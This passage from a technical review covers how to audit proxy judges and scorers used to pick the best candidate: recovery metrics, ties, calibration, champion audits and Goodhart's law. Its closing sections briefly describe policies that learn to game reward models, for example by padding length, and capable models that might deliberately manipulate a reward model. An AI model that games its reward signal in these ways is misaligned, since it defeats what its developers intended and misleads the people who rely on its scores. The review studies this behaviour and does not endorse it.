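Landesberg then compared five judges on about 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts.

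| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Pairs tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

All five judges have a higher correlation overall than within prompts. The overall correlation ranks them in the same order as their recovery, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. That swap may be chance, because the sample is a tenth the size of the main one and gives margins of roughly seven points on recovery. A team that only wanted the best of these five judges could have used the overall correlation, but would have been wrong to read Claude Sonnet 4's 0.59 as a sign that it captures most of the available gain.

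It is unclear where the reference labels came from. Landesberg names GPT-5 as the judge in the main test, where recovery was 21.0 per cent, but GPT-5 recovered 79.8 per cent in a smaller test in the same paper. In an earlier study, Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5 as the oracle, also on Chatbot Arena prompts. If the later study reused those oracle scores, its recovery figures measure how well each judge reproduces GPT-5's choices, and GPT-5.2's large lead could come partly from the two models being related. The source of the labels might therefore affect the ranking of the judges, though it does not affect the arithmetic of the split.

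### Easy candidates inflate every measure

When Landesberg added deliberately confusing answers to the four similar ones, the same judge looked far better:

| Candidates | Overall correlation | Right when scores differ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar answers | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| The same, plus a deliberately bad one | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

The judge had not changed. It put the bad answer below a normal one 98.2 per cent of the time. These easy pairs rarely end in a tie, so they dominate the pairs that count. With an even larger share of easy pairs, the overall correlation reached 0.89.

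Within-prompt measures offer no protection here, because the bad answer sits in the same prompt as the good ones. Take four answers worth 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74 and a judge that gives them all the same score. Its choice is worth 0.77 on average, which is no better than random, so recovery is zero. Now add an answer worth 0.20 and let the judge score it lower than the rest. The judge's choice is still worth 0.77, but a random choice is now worth only 0.656, and recovery becomes

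$$\frac{0.77 - 0.656}{0.80 - 0.656} \approx 79\%.$$

Average regret is 0.03 in both cases. The 79 per cent figure is a fair description only if the real system sometimes produces terrible answers, since avoiding them is then useful. Otherwise, it is an artefact of the test set. Test candidates should therefore come from the same system, with the same settings, as the candidates in use.

### Comparing answers side by side

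A judge that compares two answers directly can detect differences that it misses when it scores them separately. Landesberg tested this by having the system choose the better of two answers. Recovery was 21.1 per cent with separate scores and 61.2 per cent with direct comparison. If the judge is right with probability *p* and all gaps in quality are the same size, recovery for two answers equals $2p - 1$, so these figures correspond to 61 and 81 per cent correct choices.

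The gain did not extend to four answers. Landesberg had two judges either score each answer once or compare all six pairs, and also simulated a version with only four comparisons.

| Method | Recovery, GPT-4.1 mini (100 prompts) | Recovery, GPT-5 (40 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate scores | 26.2% | 79.8% |
| All six comparisons | 12.3% | 68.6% |
| Four comparisons | 14.5% | 73.2% |

Comparing all six pairs did worse and used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. The samples are small, and judging by the spread in the main test, 100 prompts would leave a margin of error of about 16 points on each recovery figure, so comparisons could be about as good as separate scores. In another analysis of four answers, ranking them by comparisons raised recovery from 20.7 to 51.3 per cent, but almost none of the prompts had all six comparisons. Landesberg concludes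 that comparisons help only if the judge makes them accurately enough, and warns that they can also amplify its biases. A team would need to test both methods with its own judge and pool size.

Recent methods try to choose well with fewer comparisons. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) runs a knockout tournament, which needs three matches to choose among four answers and 15 to choose among 16. In each match, several AI verifiers each examine one aspect of the two answers, and the answer that more of them prefer advances. In any knockout, one mistake can eliminate the best answer. If the better answer has an independent 80 per cent chance of winning each match, the best of four answers wins the tournament 64 per cent of the time and the best of 16 only 41 per cent. Adding verifiers makes each match more reliable, but it helps less if they tend to make the same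 mistakes.

*BOSS* (2026) deals with reasoning problems, where many solutions end in the same final answer. It compares one solution for each of the most frequent final answers, in random order, and repeats each comparison while the token budget allows. If no budget is left for any comparison, it returns the most common answer.

### Breaking ties

Ties are an old problem in translation research. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found in *Ties Matter* that metrics based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave both translations of a sentence the same score in 47 to 70 per cent of pairs. Metrics trained to output a decimal number did so in at most 1.3 per cent.

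A language model can also produce finer scores. Before it prints a score, it assigns a probability to every possible one. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) uses a verifier that averages the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities. If a model puts 60 per cent on 8 and 40 per cent on 9 for one answer, and 90 per cent on 8 and 10 per cent on 9 for another, it would most likely print 8 for both, but the weighted averages are 8.4 and 8.1.

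Another way to reduce ties is to score each answer several times and average the scores. On 500 prompts, Landesberg's judge had a tie for first place 99 per cent of the time, and averaging five scores per answer cut this to 29 per cent. Accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent, so most of the broken ties did not break in favour of better answers. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when they were close, achieved most of that gain, reaching 51.0 per cent with 7.7 calls to the judge per prompt instead of 20.

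A simulation by Landesberg also supports this. With the judge's underlying noise held fixed, a continuous score recovered 57.6 per cent of the gain, a 20-step scale 54.9 per cent, and a five-step scale 40.8 per cent. The 20-step scale lost under three percentage points, which seems too little to justify Landesberg's description of it as a meaningful bottleneck. The more likely problem is that the real judge used only a few of those steps for answers of similar quality.

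### Calibration leaves the choice alone

Calibration replaces each score *s* by *f*(*s*), where *f* is a curve fitted to oracle labels. If *f* is strictly increasing and the champion's score $S_c$ is higher than the score $S_j$ of every other answer *j*, then $f(S_c) > f(S_j)$ for every *j*, so calibration doesn't change the champion. In the example with three prompts, the proxy would still pick the worse answer each time after calibration with any such curve.

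The usual fitting method, isotonic regression, only guarantees that the curve never falls. The curve often has flat stretches, which turn different scores into equal ones. This kind of calibration can therefore create ties, but it cannot reverse a preference or break an existing tie.

Correlation, by contrast, can rise after calibration, because it depends on how close the scores are to a straight line, and calibration straightens the relation. When Landesberg calibrated all five judges, the overall correlation rose by 23 per cent on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. A team tracking only the correlation would have recorded a substantial improvement, although the judges made essentially the same choices as before.

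A calibration that also uses answer length can change the order of answers, since two answers with the same score may differ in length. It raised the overall correlation by 38 per cent and recovery by 2.6 points. But among pairs with different scores, the judges' agreement with the labels fell by 3.7 percentage points, because length broke many ties in ways that had little to do with quality.

### Asking the oracle about some prompts

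A team that can get oracle labels for a quarter of its prompts would like to use them where the judge's choice is worst. The obvious rule, asking the oracle when the judge's top two scores are close, captured only 5 per cent of the advantage that ideal targeting has over picking prompts at random in Landesberg's data. The judge's top scores were tied on nearly every prompt, so the gap between them gave almost no basis for choosing which prompts to label.

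Even with fewer ties, the closeness of the judge's scores would be an unreliable guide to when to ask the oracle. The expected gain from asking is the probability that the judge is wrong multiplied by the average loss when it is. When the margin was clear, the judge made slightly fewer errors, but those errors tended to cause larger losses, so the expected gain was roughly the same as when the margin was narrow.

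A better method was to have the judge output a 95 per cent interval for each score and to send the prompts with the widest intervals to the oracle. This captured 26 per cent of the possible advantage, and 25 per cent on 150 prompts that Landesberg had set aside. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference label only 74 per cent of the time, but they were wider where the stakes were higher. Prompting the judge to think step by step used 45 times as many tokens, and accuracy fell from 39 to 35 per cent on 300 prompts.

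### What an audit for selection should report

Landesberg recommends reporting four figures, because each can look good or bad for reasons that another reveals.

| Figure | How to compute it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation | Subtract each prompt's average from both scores, pool the deviations, correlate | It gives weight to the order of answers that nobody would choose |
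| Tie rate | Share of pairs within a prompt with equal proxy scores | A tie between equally good answers does no harm |
| Top-1 accuracy | Share of prompts on which the proxy's choice is the best answer | It counts a near miss as a complete failure |
| Recovery | Gain over random choice, divided by the largest possible gain | It rises when the pool contains obviously bad answers |

When correlations are computed separately for each prompt and then averaged, a prompt on which all the proxy's scores are tied has no defined correlation, and software usually leaves it out. Deutsch and colleagues showed that leaving out these prompts rewards a proxy for producing ties. When they rounded a translation metric's scores into a few steps, the scores for difficult sentences all tied, those sentences dropped out of the average, and the reported correlation rose by a wide margin.

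They recommend instead the share of pairs that a metric either orders correctly or correctly marks as tied. This measures a whole ranking well, but their own example shows why selection needs a different measure. Six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and gets 14 of the 15 pairs right. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and gets only nine right because it separates the four tied translations. If higher is better, choosing by the first metric gives a translation with a human score of 1, which is a recovery of 33 per cent, while choosing by the second gives the best translation.

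Computing recovery for a pool requires oracle labels for every candidate in it, since labels for the champions alone do not show how good the other candidates were. But a random sample of pools can be enough to estimate recovery. Using labels for a random quarter of the 5,000 prompts, Landesberg estimated recovery at 22.2 per cent, with an interval from 18.1 to 26.2. With a tenth, the estimate was 23.2 per cent, with an interval from 17.3 to 29.1. About 500 prompts, or 2,000 labelled answers, were enough to show that this judge was better than chance and far from perfect.

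Landesberg sorts the claims that people make for a judge into four levels of validity:

| Level | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation validity | High overall agreement with the oracle | Whether the judge can rank answers to one prompt |
| Level validity | Correct averages for each system after calibration | Whether it orders single answers correctly |
| Directional validity | A positive correlation within prompts | Whether selection gains much |
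| Decision validity | High recovery or top-1 accuracy | Why it is high or low |

A judge can have one kind of validity and lack another. The proxy in the three-prompt example has correlation validity and level validity but lacks the other two. The judge in the 24-prompt pilot had a positive within-prompt correlation and almost no recovery. Decision validity does not require directional validity. If four answers are worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and a proxy scores them 1.00, 0, 0 and 0.99, the correlation is about −0.49, yet the proxy picks the best answer. It would pick the worst one if the best were missing from the pool, so its success here is weak evidence that it would succeed on other pools. This proxy fails the ordinal criterion, which requires the right order for every pair with a large enough gap.

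Landesberg also suggests thresholds for within-prompt correlation when choosing one answer from four. A correlation of about 0.25 is weak, recovery becomes useful in practice at about 0.4, and 75 per cent recovery requires about 0.76. These numbers come from one kind of prompt, one scoring format and one set of similar systems. They do not fit the main result closely. The same calculation gives 0.17 as the correlation needed for 25 per cent recovery, but the judge with 0.27 recovered only 21 per cent. The reference labels are also a proxy for quality, and random errors in them would lower the measured recovery of a good judge. To know what its own judge recovers, a team needs to measure it with its own candidates and an oracle it has checked.

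## Auditing the candidates a proxy selects

A team can label every candidate in a pool of four answers, but not in a pool of 10,000 possible catalysts. In the larger pool, it may be able to evaluate only the candidate the proxy scores highest, which usually turns out worse than its score predicts.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the score of the selected option tends to overstate its value even if every score is unbiased. Suppose three options are each worth zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Picking the option with the highest estimate means picking the largest of the three errors, which averages 0.85.

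The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then often chosen for its true value rather than for an error in its estimate. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report a disappointment of 0.54 when the three true values are one unit apart. They had originally published 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation.

Larger pools make the problem worse. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the candidates are equally good, the top score is too high by about 0.15 on average with 10 candidates, 0.25 with 100 and 0.32 with 1,000. Ma and Zhao prove that the average excess is at most

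$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(N+1)}$$

for *N* candidates, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a normal error. The bound holds even if the errors are correlated, and gives 0.30 for 100 candidates. It does not hold for errors with heavier tails.

If the candidates are equally good, regret is zero whichever one the proxy selects. Harm arises when someone compares the winner's inflated score with a more reliable number. For example, a company might replace a catalyst that it knows has a true value of 0.70 with a winner that scores 0.85 but has a true value of only 0.60.

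### Shrinking the top score

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they describe as disciplined scepticism. Suppose the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance $\tau^2$, and the proxy adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Then the average true value of candidates with score *s* is

$$E[f \mid S = s] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(s - m).$$

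The correction moves each score towards the mean, and moves it further when the proxy is noisier. If the mean *m* is 0.5 and the standard deviations of the true values and the proxy's noise are both 0.1, the correction halves each score's distance from the mean. The top score among 100 candidates then averages about 0.85, and its corrected value averages 0.68, which is also the average true value of the top-scoring candidate. The formula needs no term for the size of the pool because it already gives the average true value at each score, and the winner is chosen by score alone.

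The best candidate in such a pool has a true value of about 0.75 on average, so an average regret of 0.07 remains. Shrinkage cannot reduce this regret when all scores are equally noisy, because it leaves their order unchanged. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. With the same mean and spread of true values, a score of 0.90 with an error of 0.2 shrinks to 0.58, while a score of 0.80 with an error of 0.05 shrinks only to 0.74.

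The correction is inaccurate when its assumptions are wrong. A team that assumes the noise is 0.05 when it is really 0.1 would correct the average top score to 0.78, which is still 0.10 too high. The correction is also inaccurate if the proxy greatly overrates one kind of candidate. Suppose one candidate in the pool has a true value of 0.50, but the proxy adds an extra 0.5 because the candidate is unlike anything in its training data. That candidate will score about 1.0 and usually win, and shrinkage lowers its score only to 0.75.

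*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several ways to correct the estimated effect of the winning treatment in a randomised experiment, and none was best in every case. The uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed greatly. When they were similar, it was better to measure the winner on separate data, as Chou and colleagues did with launch rules. A new oracle evaluation of the candidate a proxy selects has the same advantage, because it uses data that played no part in the selection.

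### Errors that a random sample misses

Teams often check a proxy by evaluating a random sample of candidates. Suppose the sample shows that the proxy overrates a share *p* of candidates by more than some tolerance. The probability that it overrates the champion of a pool of *N* independent candidates by that much is

$$P(\text{champion overrated}) \;\le\; 1 - (1-p)^N \;\le\; Np,$$

because the champion can only be overrated if the pool contains an overrated candidate. The first limit is exact in the worst case, where every overrated candidate scores higher than all the others. If *p* is 0.1 per cent and the pool has 1,000 candidates, the champion is then overrated 63 per cent of the time. A random sample of 300 candidates would probably contain no overrated candidate at all.

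A random sample can also make a safe proxy look dangerous. If a proxy scores worthless candidates at 0.3 instead of 0, but scores good ones correctly at around 0.9, its errors never change which candidate is selected. The share of overrated candidates in the sample doesn't show whether they score near the top.

If each pool has 100 candidates, an auditor who samples candidates at random can guarantee that at most 1 per cent of champions are overrated only by showing that *p* is at most about 0.01 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs about 30,000 oracle evaluations with no overrated candidates.

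### Evaluating champions instead

Ma and Zhao's alternative is to audit the selection itself:

1. Fix the proxy, the size of the pool and the largest acceptable error.
2. Draw a pool from the same source that will supply candidates in use.
3. Find the candidate with the highest proxy score.
4. Evaluate that candidate with the oracle, and record a failure if the proxy overrated it by more than the acceptable error.
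5. Repeat with a new pool each time, for a number of rounds chosen in advance.

About 300 rounds without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A proxy that failed more often would complete 299 rounds without a failure with probability below $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. Each round needs one oracle evaluation, so the audit needs about a hundredth as many evaluations as the random one, a reduction by a factor of *N*.

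A proxy's failure rate has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. A proxy that fails in 0.5 per cent of pools would pass this audit only 22 per cent of the time, and one that fails in 0.1 per cent would pass 74 per cent of the time. A team can plan a longer audit of about 470 rounds that tolerates one failure.

### A guarantee about regret costs more

Labels for champions alone do not reveal whether the proxy gave a much better candidate a low score.

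To check for regret, Ma and Zhao add one randomly drawn candidate to each round and evaluate it too. Let $q$ be the probability that the extra candidate is better than the champion of a separate pool of $N-1$ candidates by more than $\varepsilon$. Then

$$P(\text{regret} > \varepsilon) \le Nq.$$

Suppose some candidate in the pool beats the champion by more than $\varepsilon$. Removing that candidate leaves the champion in place, so this is the case the audit tests, where a new candidate is compared with the champion of $N-1$ others. Each of the $N$ candidates has probability at most $q$ of beating the champion of the others by this margin, so the probability that any of them does is at most $Nq$.

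Keeping the failure rate below $\rho$ therefore requires $q \le \rho/N$. With pools of 100 and a limit of 10 per cent, the audit needs at least 2,995 rounds, or 5,990 oracle calls.

No other kind of audit can avoid this growth with $N/\rho$. Suppose a proxy gives the lowest possible score to half of all candidates. This does no harm if they are no better than the rest, but the proxy fails if a small group of them is excellent. They all have the same score, so an auditor can find such a group only by evaluating candidates one by one. Ma and Zhao's proof uses groups that each contain a fraction $2\rho/N$ of the candidates, so the low-scoring half has about $N/(4\rho)$ groups, any of which could be the excellent one.

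The lower bound grows at the same rate as the audit's number of oracle calls, but it is much smaller. For pools of 100 and a limit of 10 per cent, any audit that approves the harmless proxy at least half the time and the harmful one at most 5 per cent of the time must use at least about 112 oracle calls on average. This audit uses 5,990, so one that uses far fewer may be possible.

The certificate is also conservative, because it counts extra candidates that the proxy would have selected. With a perfect proxy, $\varepsilon = 0$ and no ties, a new candidate beats the best of 99 others with probability 1/100, so the bound on the failure rate is 100 × 1/100, or 100 per cent, although the true rate is zero. On one simulated problem with several nearly equal peaks, the bound for a perfect proxy was about 73 per cent even with a tolerance of 5 per cent of the range. Counting only the better candidates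 that the proxy ranks below the champion would remove this excess without more oracle calls.

### Tests on 432 fitted models

Ma and Zhao's 432 models covered three design tasks. The candidates in the first two were 1,152 settings for a gradient-boosting model that predicts the course of diabetes and 576 settings for a support vector machine that classifies breast tumours. The third task used NAS-Bench-201, an existing table of 15,625 designs for image-recognition networks and the accuracy of each after training.

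Each of the six conditions had 72 models from six families, including random forests and linear regression. For each task, half of the models were trained on representative candidates and the rest only on candidates from the worse half. The second condition is common in design work, which aims to find something better than anything made so far.

On the breast tumour task, two linear models were trained with the same recipe on the same kind of data. In a random audit, the first overrated 24.7 per cent of candidates by more than the tolerance, and the second overrated 25.2 per cent. With pools of 1,000 candidates, the first overrated the champion in 0 per cent of pools and the second in 100 per cent.

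The models split similarly on the diabetes task. Of ten linear models with random-audit rates between 28 and 33 per cent, four almost always overrated the champion in large pools and five almost never did. In a separate check, the linear models that overrated their champions were mostly those whose top-ranked candidates were far from their training data. This distance did not identify the boosted trees with the same problem, so evaluating champions remains the safer test.

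The table shows the absolute correlation between regret and each of three measures in pools of 100. The champion comparison is $q$, the rate at which a random extra candidate beats the champion.

| Task and training data | Champion comparison, many rounds | Champion comparison, 120 rounds | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Diabetes, worse half only | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
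| Breast tumours, representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Breast tumours, worse half only | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Image networks, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Image networks, worse half only | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The near-perfect figures for many rounds are unsurprising, since the champion comparison simulates the decision whose regret it should predict. The column for 120 rounds is more useful because a team could realistically run an audit of that size, and the comparison still predicts regret better than $R^2$ in every condition. $R^2$ was a reasonable guide on the two smaller tasks, but a team could not have told from $R^2$ alone whether this held for its own task.

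Ma and Zhao also compared the champion audit with a standard method for setting a lower limit on a candidate's value. The standard method evaluates 120 random candidates, measures how much the proxy overrates them, and subtracts a margin from each score so that about 80 per cent of candidates should be worth at least their adjusted score. This worked for random candidates, but the share of champions below their limit ranged from 0 to 99 per cent across 16 models. When the limits were based on 120 champions instead, they failed in at most 15 per cent of cases for every model.

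### Proxies may propose, but only the oracle may certify

Many searches alternate between fitting a model and choosing what to evaluate next. Ma and Zhao let a team use any model to propose candidates, even one trained on its own predictions. But the team may use only oracle evaluations to rule out a candidate, decide to stop or report a value. A bad model can then waste oracle calls, but the stated confidence in the conclusions still holds.

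Recording predictions as measurements can produce complete confidence in the wrong answer. Suppose candidate A is worth 0 and candidate B is worth 1, but the model predicts the reverse. The program never calls the oracle, and it records 1 for A and 0 for B each time it queries the model. Its confidence intervals narrow as the records accumulate, until they no longer overlap and the program certifies A as the better candidate.

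The mistake is to count predictions as measurements. Prediction-powered inference avoids it by correcting the predictions with oracle labels.

In a search on the diabetes task, a team that followed the rule needed 94 oracle evaluations to reach a target quality with help from a good model, and 204 when it tried settings at random. With a model trained only on poor settings, the search was slower than random for most of its budget, but it still reported real measurements. When Ma and Zhao trusted that model without checking, it predicted 0.43 for a setting whose true value was 0.34.

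### Licences and when they expire

A licence is a guarantee, earned by an audit, that covers one trained proxy, one kind of decision and one source of candidates. Ma and Zhao describe three licences, each with a different guarantee. The audit requirements below are for pools of 100, a failure rate of at most 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence.

| Licence | What it promises about future champions | Oracle calls |
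|---|---|---|
| Honesty | The proxy rarely overrates them by more than a set amount | 29, if there are no failures |
| Value floor | Their true value is rarely below a set floor | 240 |
| Selection | Their regret is rarely above a set amount | At least 5,990 |

For a value floor, the team evaluates the champions of many pools and sets the floor near the bottom of the results. With 120 champions, for example, the team can set the floor at the twelfth-lowest value and be 95 per cent confident that at most 20 per cent of future champions will fall below it. A poor proxy still gets a valid licence, but its low floor shows that its champions are not very good. This is often all a team needs to know, and establishing it takes far less work than establishing a guarantee about regret.

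Approval to use a proxy should not carry over after retraining, because the same training procedure can produce a model that makes different errors on the highest-scoring candidates. Ma and Zhao trained two deliberately cautious models in the same way on the breast tumour task. In audits of randomly chosen candidates, the models overrated 9.0 and 11.6 per cent. The first worked well when used for selection, but the second overrated 30 per cent of the top candidates it picked from pools of 100.

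An audit no longer justifies using a proxy once the candidates or the objective change. The team usually cannot measure how far the candidates have shifted, so it has to repeat the audit. It cannot use the proxy's own predictions in the new audit, because that would treat predictions as measurements.

Ma and Zhao tested expiry on the image networks by adding more and more weak designs to the pools. The theoretical guarantee was useless at a shift of 0.03 in total variation distance, but no licence exceeded its 20 per cent failure limit until the shift reached about 0.2. At a shift of 0.39, the worst licence failed for 27 per cent of champions. A new audit of 120 champions restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. Old licences may therefore last longer than the theory guarantees, at least when the new candidates are weaker, since weak candidates seldom win. The experiment did not include weak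 new candidates with high scores.

Another test used the same candidates but changed the objective to accuracy on two other sets of images. All 24 renewed licences held, but the change was mild, since the new objectives had rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with the old one.

### When an audited proxy saves oracle calls

If a team must prove which item on a fixed list is best, and knowing the value of one item doesn't help predict another's, a proxy does not reduce the oracle evidence required, because every item needs its own. On the diabetes task, many settings were nearly tied, so certifying that a setting fell short of the best by no more than 5 per cent of the range took an average of 480,555 noisy oracle calls, compared with 340 for a recommendation without certification.

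A proxy can save many oracle calls when any sufficiently good candidate will do and new candidates take very little compute to generate. Suppose the team wants image networks from the top 1 per cent. Evaluating networks at random takes about 100 oracle calls to find each one. In the experiment, the proxy's top pick from a pool of 100 was in the top 1 per cent 25.3 per cent of the time, so evaluating only these picks took about 4 calls for each good network.

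Training and auditing the proxy took another 320 calls. Spread over *T* good designs, the cost of each is

$$\frac{1}{0.253} + \frac{320}{T}$$

oracle calls. For 100 designs this is about 7, a 14-fold saving, and the proxy pays for itself from the fourth design. The audit also finds some good designs itself. At the same success rate, about 30 of its 120 champions would be in the top 1 per cent, and the formula ignores them.

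The baseline is random evaluation, and a search that learned from its own oracle results would need fewer calls than this baseline. All three tasks are computer benchmarks with complete tables of true values. A chemist's oracle is noisier, and the next batch of candidates may differ from the last without anyone noticing.

When a proxy fails its audit, the most efficient way to repair it is to evaluate its highest-scoring candidates with the oracle. Ma and Zhao took perfect predictions for 12,000 simulated candidates and inflated some of them. Correcting the highest predictions first restored the selection licence after 50 to 530 oracle calls, whereas correcting predictions at random had not restored it in any case after 6,400 calls.

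### A disputed oracle in an autonomous laboratory

A champion audit relies on the oracle to recognise a good candidate, which can be difficult, as a dispute over new materials shows. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. The paper reports that the lab made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable or nearly so. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays. Machine-learning models identified the compounds from the scattering pattern, and an automated fitting procedure confirmed the result. An attempt counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product.

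Nobody had measured X-ray patterns for these targets, so the software simulated them from the predicted structures. The predictions assign each kind of atom its own positions. In real crystals, different metals often share positions at random, and the X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can be almost identical.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that they counted as full successes. For 24 compounds, there was no evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known. The fit to the X-ray data was very poor for 18, and three were already in the standard database. Some compounds had more than one problem. Five of the compounds reported as new were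 probably variants of Naples yellow, a family of pigments used since ancient Egypt.

Szymanski and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction* (2026). They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this analysis. The correction also explains that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the word no longer appears in the title. The original paper had also stated, however, that 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports, to its authors' knowledge. The correction removes one compound from the discussion because it had been in the training data by mistake.

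The two sides still disagree about what the laboratory made, but the corrected account no longer supports a claim of dozens of scientific discoveries. Ma and Zhao cite the dispute as a case where most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known. That is the critics' conclusion, and it leaves out the 36 claimed successes that the later analysis confirmed.

The A-Lab ran its automated analysis on every compound it made. Critics object that this analysis looked for the predicted structure without ruling out known ones, so the prediction and the check could share the same mistake. More checks of the same kind would not have resolved this objection. Leeman and colleagues recommend testing whether known materials explain the data equally well, and measuring a sample's chemical composition as well as its structure.

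The problem has come up again with MatterGen, Microsoft's model for proposing new materials. To demonstrate the model, researchers used it to predict a tantalum chromium oxide, which they then made in a disordered form. Juelsholt, in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the compound was already known and was in MatterGen's training data.

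## How a proxy fails when optimisation against it grows stronger

Auditing the highest-scoring candidate from each pool of 1,000 shows how a proxy performs at that level of optimisation. Training can apply much stronger optimisation, because a policy may produce millions of answers and each update moves it towards higher-scoring ones. Whether true value keeps rising with the score depends largely on the proxy's rarest and largest errors, which a test on ordinary candidates seldom reveals.

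### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can fail under optimisation. In the regressional variant, the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal, so selecting for a high score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidates will be less exceptional in skill than in height. The optimizer's curse is an effect of this kind, and shrinking the scores corrects for it.

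In the extremal variant, selection reaches a range where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal one to extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

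The causal variant occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. For example, informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to reward length. A policy trained on it then writes longer answers that are no better, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains.

In the adversarial variant, someone with different aims manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* leaves this variant out because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. It warns that its results may not hold for models that can.

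### Rat tails and peacock tails

In Hanoi in 1902, French colonial officials who feared plague paid a bounty for every dead rat, and later for every rat's tail. Soon people saw rats without tails in the city, perhaps because catchers had cut off the tails and let the rats go so they could breed. Some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, they released the rats, and the rat population surged.

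John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that the same mechanism, which they call proxy failure, operates in biology, economics and machine learning. A regulator, such as a government, a market or part of a brain, rewards or selects agents by a proxy for some goal. Pressure towards failure arises if this feedback has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that they can raise the proxy without serving the goal.

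A proxy can fail without anyone intending it to. Employees may knowingly raise a performance indicator at the firm's expense, but no such intent is needed for addictive drugs to raise dopamine, one of the brain's signals of value, or for a training algorithm to find outputs that score well without doing what the developer wanted.

Optimisation pressure does not always make a proxy fail. John and colleagues expect proxies to diverge less when the regulator itself faces selection. A firm that keeps rewarding the wrong indicator eventually goes bankrupt, while a public institution without that threat may keep a bad proxy for a long time.

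One of their examples is the peacock's tail, which peahens may use as a proxy for healthy offspring even though a large tail can make a male less healthy. The ecologist Peter Nonacs disputes in a published commentary that this is a failure. He argues that a peahen's evolutionary goal is to have many grandchildren, and that the tail is an accurate proxy for that goal because sons with large tails attract more mates.

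John and colleagues accept this description as valid, but reply that whether something counts as a failure always depends on whose goal one considers. A population of peafowl that never developed elaborate tails would waste less energy and have greater average fitness. The objection weakens the claim that nature contains proxy failures independent of an observer's choice of goal. It matters less to a company or a laboratory, which can state its true objective before choosing a proxy.

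In response to other commentaries, they distinguished two kinds of failure. A proxy may be poor from the start (open failure), or it may become worse because people optimise it (closed failure). Relying more heavily on a proxy may still help with an open failure, but it tends to make a closed failure worse.

### Why the largest errors matter most

Suppose a candidate's score is $S = V + \xi$, where $V$ is its true value and $\xi$ is the proxy's error. If $V$ and $\xi$ are independent standard normal variables, a candidate with score $t$ has an expected true value of $t/2$. The proxy overstates the gain by a factor of two, but stronger optimisation still increases the expected true value.

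In the last column of the table, the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. The error follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the true value is still normal.

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
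| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.04 |

With two normal variables, a total of 10 is far more likely to come from two fives than from a ten and a zero, because the normal density falls steeply. If the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score is more likely to come from a huge error and an ordinary true value, so as the score rises, the expected true value returns to zero, the average of all candidates. If the true value has the heavy tail and the error does not, extreme scores mostly reflect real value, and selection keeps working.

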